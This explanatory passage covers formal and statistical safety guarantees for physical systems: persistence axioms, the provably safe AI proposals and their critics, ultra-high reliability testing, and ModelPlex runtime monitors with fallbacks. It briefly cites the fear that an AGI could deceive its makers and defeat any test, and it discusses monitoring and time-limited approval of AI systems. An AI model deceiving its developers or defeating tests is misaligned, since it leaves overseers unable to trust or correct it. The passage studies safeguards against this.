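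The agent also needs new data to find out how well the latch works now. It can't use the results that triggered the alarm, because it stopped testing when they looked worst. Four failures in a row can trigger the alarm, but they are poor evidence that the latch now always fails. If the agent resumes testing with a fixed plan and the latch opens 598 times in a row, it can again claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%. That claim needs a new persistence axiom, which covers the new trials and the next use of the door.

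### What the agent can prove when there is no alarm

An agent that has seen no alarm can't conclude that nothing has changed. A small change may take hundreds of thousands of trials to detect, and a recent one may not show in the data yet. If the failure rate rose to 1% three trials ago, there is a 97% chance that the latch has opened every time since.

The agent can make a claim about older changes. A latch that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of opening on 299 trials in a row. If the latch opened on all of the last 299 trials before a check planned in advance, the agent can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate did not stay at 1% or more throughout those trials.

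The agent has to add a persistence axiom to say anything about the next trial. Suppose again that the chance of a jump before any trial is at most 1 in 100,000, and that the rate is constant between jumps. The chance of a jump during the last 299 trials or just before the next one is then at most 0.3%. By the union bound, the agent can claim the next trial's failure rate is below 1%, with an error probability of at most 5.3%. This holds however often the latch changed before those 299 trials.

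## Proofs about physical systems that rest on measured models

The agent can't rely on its latch tomorrow without a persistence axiom, and it can't get one from any record. Engineers who want to prove that a robot, a car or a laboratory machine is safe have the same problem. Since 2023, several AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should act on the physical world only with a proof of safety. Critics answer that nobody can produce such proofs for anything outside a computer, but the two sides often mean different things by "proof".

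### The proof and the evidence for its model

Suppose the agent steers a robot towards the door, and the robot must never hit it, even if the latch sticks. An engineer models the robot with two numbers, its speed and its distance from the door, and assumes that full braking reduces the speed by at least 2 metres per second every second. The robot then needs at most v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v, or 0.56 metres from 1.5 metres per second. The engineer can prove that a robot that always stays at least its stopping distance from the door never hits it.

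This proof derives the safety property from the model but doesn't establish that the brakes are as strong as the model assumes. To find that out, the engineer has to test them on different floors, and the tests yield a confidence level under further assumptions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which deals with software-controlled machines, likewise states that a safety proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

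### The case for requiring proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most tasks, could deceive its makers and defeat any test. But no AGI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem in a sound system. Proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, and a program of only 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that the program meets a specification, and trust only the checker.

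They want to extend this to hardware. A chip would run only programs that come with a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would also need a valid proof to operate. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones, and the proof requirement stops them at every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. The theorem states that any sentence true under every interpretation that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.

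The conclusion is right for a finite program that the axioms describe completely, because the axioms then determine what happens in every run. For a physical system, the lack of a proof shows only that a violation is consistent with the axioms, just as the breaking latch is consistent with the agent's axioms even if the latch on its door is steady.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

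They mainly argue that tests alone rely on strong assumptions, in particular that the system will meet the same kinds of input in use as in testing. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, so one can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This conclusion is weak, since 95% confidence would take three million miles, and it no longer holds if other drivers change their behaviour once they are used to driverless cars.

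### How each proposal treats uncertainty

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss uncertainty about the world only briefly. They write that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. But in an appendix of open problems, they call for two methods that a proof about the robot's brakes would need. One would prove that bad outcomes have probabilities below a set limit, and the other would bound the error from treating a lock or a motor as a computation.

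Dalrymple and colleagues build uncertainty into the definition of their programme. They require the world model to cover all effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution. They describe several ways to do this, which look like this for the robot:

- The world model can be a probability distribution over many models, for example with different braking strengths, which the system updates as data arrive. (Bounds on the probability of harm then depend on the prior, as with those of Bengio and colleagues.)
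- The model can list possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. It might allow a person in the corridor to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the robot is safe whatever the person does.
- The engineer can put a limit on how often the model is wrong and subtract the corresponding risk from the guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier that has used a model to prove that a system meets its specification for *n* steps. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, they calculate that the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance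 of an error at each step, the union bound guarantees nothing after 10,000 steps.

To guarantee safety over 10,000 steps with 99% probability, the engineer needs an ε of about one in a million. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about three million i.i.d. steps without a model error, by the zero-failure bound.

A list of possible behaviours avoids the need for a probability, but the list must include whatever actually happens. A longer list is more likely to include it but makes the proof harder. If the list allows people to step out from any doorway at any moment, the robot may be provably safe only when it stands still.

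Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. The scale starts with no world model and rises through black-box simulators and models audited by human experts to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top of the scale, the specification holds in every possible world, so the proof needs no world model. By the two-environments argument, however, such a specification can't guarantee that the latch will open or that the robot will stop. It can only restrict what the program does with its inputs, for example by forbidding it to send a drive command while the sensor reports a shut door.

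### What the critics dispute

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. He also thinks modern AI models, with their billions of numbers, are far too large for existing verification tools.

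Other critics cite machines that engineers have already verified. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain design faults in its software. That result did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. Self-driving cars also use verified components, but no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. These critics conclude from such cases that engineers can at best expect guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, and only over short periods.

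DNA synthesis is their main example. Proving that a new sequence can't harm anyone would require an accurate model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single bacterium with an artificially small genome covered 20 minutes of its life. Even with a perfect model, starting the simulation would require detailed measurements of the body. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine's design still has to check whether the physical machine matches that design.

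Defenders reply that they want engineers to design systems whose safety is easy to verify, rather than to verify arbitrary ones. Known physics covers nearly everything that happens in daily life, and each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules with safety margins that long experience supports. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, could refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by a safety board, without having to predict the sequence's effects. The proof would only have to show that nobody can make the machine synthesise anything else.

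This reply works well for the list, but it narrows the claim, because the board still needs ordinary biological evidence that the listed sequences are harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for more in 2023. They wanted AI systems to produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of guarantee: machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and an AI that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound. The critics' objection applies to that bound.

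The appeal to physics is weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. But the laws of physics don't determine how much rust is on a bolt. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and note that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone. Engineers rarely derive a brake's behaviour from particle physics. They use approximations for particular materials and conditions, fitted to measurements.

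Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so it is reasonable to assume that people can build sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI carrying out a dangerous plan needs to predict the results of that one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's model also doesn't have to be one that people can inspect.

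Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, criticizes the specification rather than the world model. He argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. He also reports ongoing work in which he proves that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This worst-case result does not rule out proofs for systems that engineers have designed to be simple. Young instead proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. For the robot, this could be a motor too weak to exceed walking speed. Such a limit needs fewer assumptions than a proof about the software, but someone still has to measure the motor.

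The two sides agree on several points. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accurate world models, precise specifications and large-scale verification are difficult, and that a readable model of human behaviour may not be accurate. They expect AI to create unprecedented situations, and they want to combine proofs with tests and other methods. Defenders also grant that formal methods are not yet widely used and that adopting them widely would be hard. The critics accept that verification removes software bugs, and most of them expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Hatfield-Dodds favours a mix of methods that includes verification. The two sides still disagree about how accurate a model of a complex environment can become, and whether that accuracy will come soon enough to matter.

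### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers of aircraft controls faced a similar problem long before this debate. They often require that a critical system fail less than once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, a test that supports such a claim with 95% confidence has to run for about three times the target interval without a failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
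|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A unit that just meets it runs for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 units on test at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

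They then examined three ways to shorten the test. One is to run it faster than real time, which helps if a system rarely receives an input. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average time to a failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second and already uses most of its computer's speed.

Programmers can also extrapolate a program's failure rate by testing it, repairing each bug they find, and fitting a curve to the falling rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended such curves for six programs. Even if the curves stayed accurate far beyond the data, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

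The third is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once per second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be up to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers make similar mistakes.

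Even a long test may not reveal that software versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a test of 100 years still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who assumed independence would then estimate a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

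Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an autonomous vehicle could detect objects with several kinds of sensor, and that a developer could screen inputs for malicious content with several different AI models. They note that the failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent. AI models trained on similar data may share blind spots, just as programmers share habits of thought.

### What engineers rely on instead

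Since no test can establish such low failure rates, engineers need reasons to trust a finished system other than its record. They can divide the problem into physical failures and design errors. For physical failures, they measure the failure rates of individual parts and calculate the system's rate from them. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that processors with separate power supplies and housings fail independently, though nobody can prove or test this at the required level.

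To check for design errors, engineers can use a proof that covers every input the specification allows, including inputs that a test would not reach in 100,000 years. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are feasible only if the designer plans for them. They also recommend using few interacting components, because reliability becomes intractable to calculate when there are many.

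Standards combine these methods with tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software for the most critical systems, but warns that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

A proof that rests on a measured model doesn't remove the difficulty with rare failures. If the robot may hit the door at most once in a billion hours, the model's assumptions must fail less often than that, and no feasible test of this robot can show that they do. But the engineer can also draw on tests of thousands of similar brakes, overload tests, and knowledge of how the materials wear. This is the strongest part of the defenders' case, because a well-tested engineering model has far more evidence behind it than any one machine could supply. That evidence helps only if the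 new machine resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

The engineer can also leave a margin. If measurements suggest that the brakes can slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared, the proof can assume only half of that. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot then has to keep 1.13 metres free instead of 0.56. It moves more slowly near doors, but the proof still holds on a wet floor that halves the grip.

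### ModelPlex

Engineers can also check the model while the machine is running. The best-developed method is ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, which generates monitors from a verified model along with proofs that the monitors are correct. For the robot, it works as follows:

1. The engineer writes a model that combines the program's decisions with the physics between them. Every tenth of a second, the program either brakes or accelerates by up to 1 metre per second squared. Braking reduces the speed at a rate of at least 2 metres per second squared.
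2. Before the robot moves, the engineer proves that if it starts with enough free distance, every state it can reach in the model is safe.
3. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula about two successive states. The formula is true only if the model permits the robot to get from the earlier speed and distance to the later ones.
4. While the robot drives, a small program puts the measured values into the formula, which at this stage contains only arithmetic.
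5. If the formula is true, the later state inherits the safety proof. If it is false, the monitor hands control to a fallback, such as an emergency brake.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the measurements complete the proof at run time. The monitor checks at each step whether the real robot is following the model, so the engineer doesn't have to show in advance that it always will.

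The monitor can do this in two ways. First, it can check each decision against the model before the decision takes effect. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the door and moving at 1.5 metres per second when its neural network outputs a command to accelerate. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, the robot would have moved 0.16 metres and would need another 0.64 metres to stop. The total, 0.80 metres, is less than the distance to the door, so the monitor allows the command. If the robot were only 0.70 metres from the door, the monitor would block the command and brake. Nobody has to verify the network, because the monitor blocks its unsafe commands before they reach the motor.

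The monitor can also compare the robot's measured speed with the model's prediction. If the robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second, its speed after a tenth of a second should be at most 1.3. If the sensor reports 1.4, something in the model is wrong, perhaps because the floor is wet.

With accurate sensors, a single reading outside the model's strict limits on braking strength is enough to refute the model. If the model gave only probabilities for braking strength, the monitor would have the same detection delays as CUSUM.

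### What the monitor secures and what it assumes

Mitsch and Platzer's central theorem guarantees that the system is safe if the formula is true for the current measurements and decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds that a monitor can detect departures from the model only through their physical effects. The monitor detects them at the earliest possible moment, so in the model the system could still recover if the fallback took over when the departure began.

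In the real corridor, that may be too late. Suppose the robot starts to brake at 0.70 metres, and the wet floor halves its braking strength. When the monitor detects the weaker braking, the robot is 0.56 metres from the door and still moving at 1.4 metres per second. It needs 0.98 metres to stop. The emergency brake uses the same wheels on the same floor, so the robot hits the door at about 0.9 metres per second. The monitor worked correctly, but the emergency brake relied on the same assumption about braking strength that had failed.

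A better fallback relies on weaker assumptions than the main system does. The robot could have a soft bumper that makes such a collision harmless, or the engineer could use the larger braking distance from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both monitoring and a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They note that switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. In their example, the car's backup uses a more limited safety specification and a less demanding model of its surroundings.

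The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the distance sensor always reads 20 centimetres too much, successive readings are still consistent with each other, so the formula stays true while the robot drives into the door. If the sensor's errors are random, the monitor raises constant false alarms unless the engineer allows a tolerance, and the proof must then cover every true state within that tolerance.

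Checking the formula can't reveal a change in something the model leaves out. If the model includes only speed and distance, the monitor won't detect that the latch's bolt has sheared off. The check also can't reveal a mistake in the specification. If the engineer defined safety as never hitting the door, the robot can run over somebody's foot without violating the formula.

Finally, each check covers a step that has already happened. A thousand successful checks show that the robot followed its model a thousand times, a finite record like the latch's. Before the next step, the monitor can verify that the program's decision is safe if the brakes and floor behave as the model assumes for another tenth of a second. Assuming that they will is still a persistence axiom, but a much weaker one than assuming it for the robot's whole lifetime. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving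 an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.
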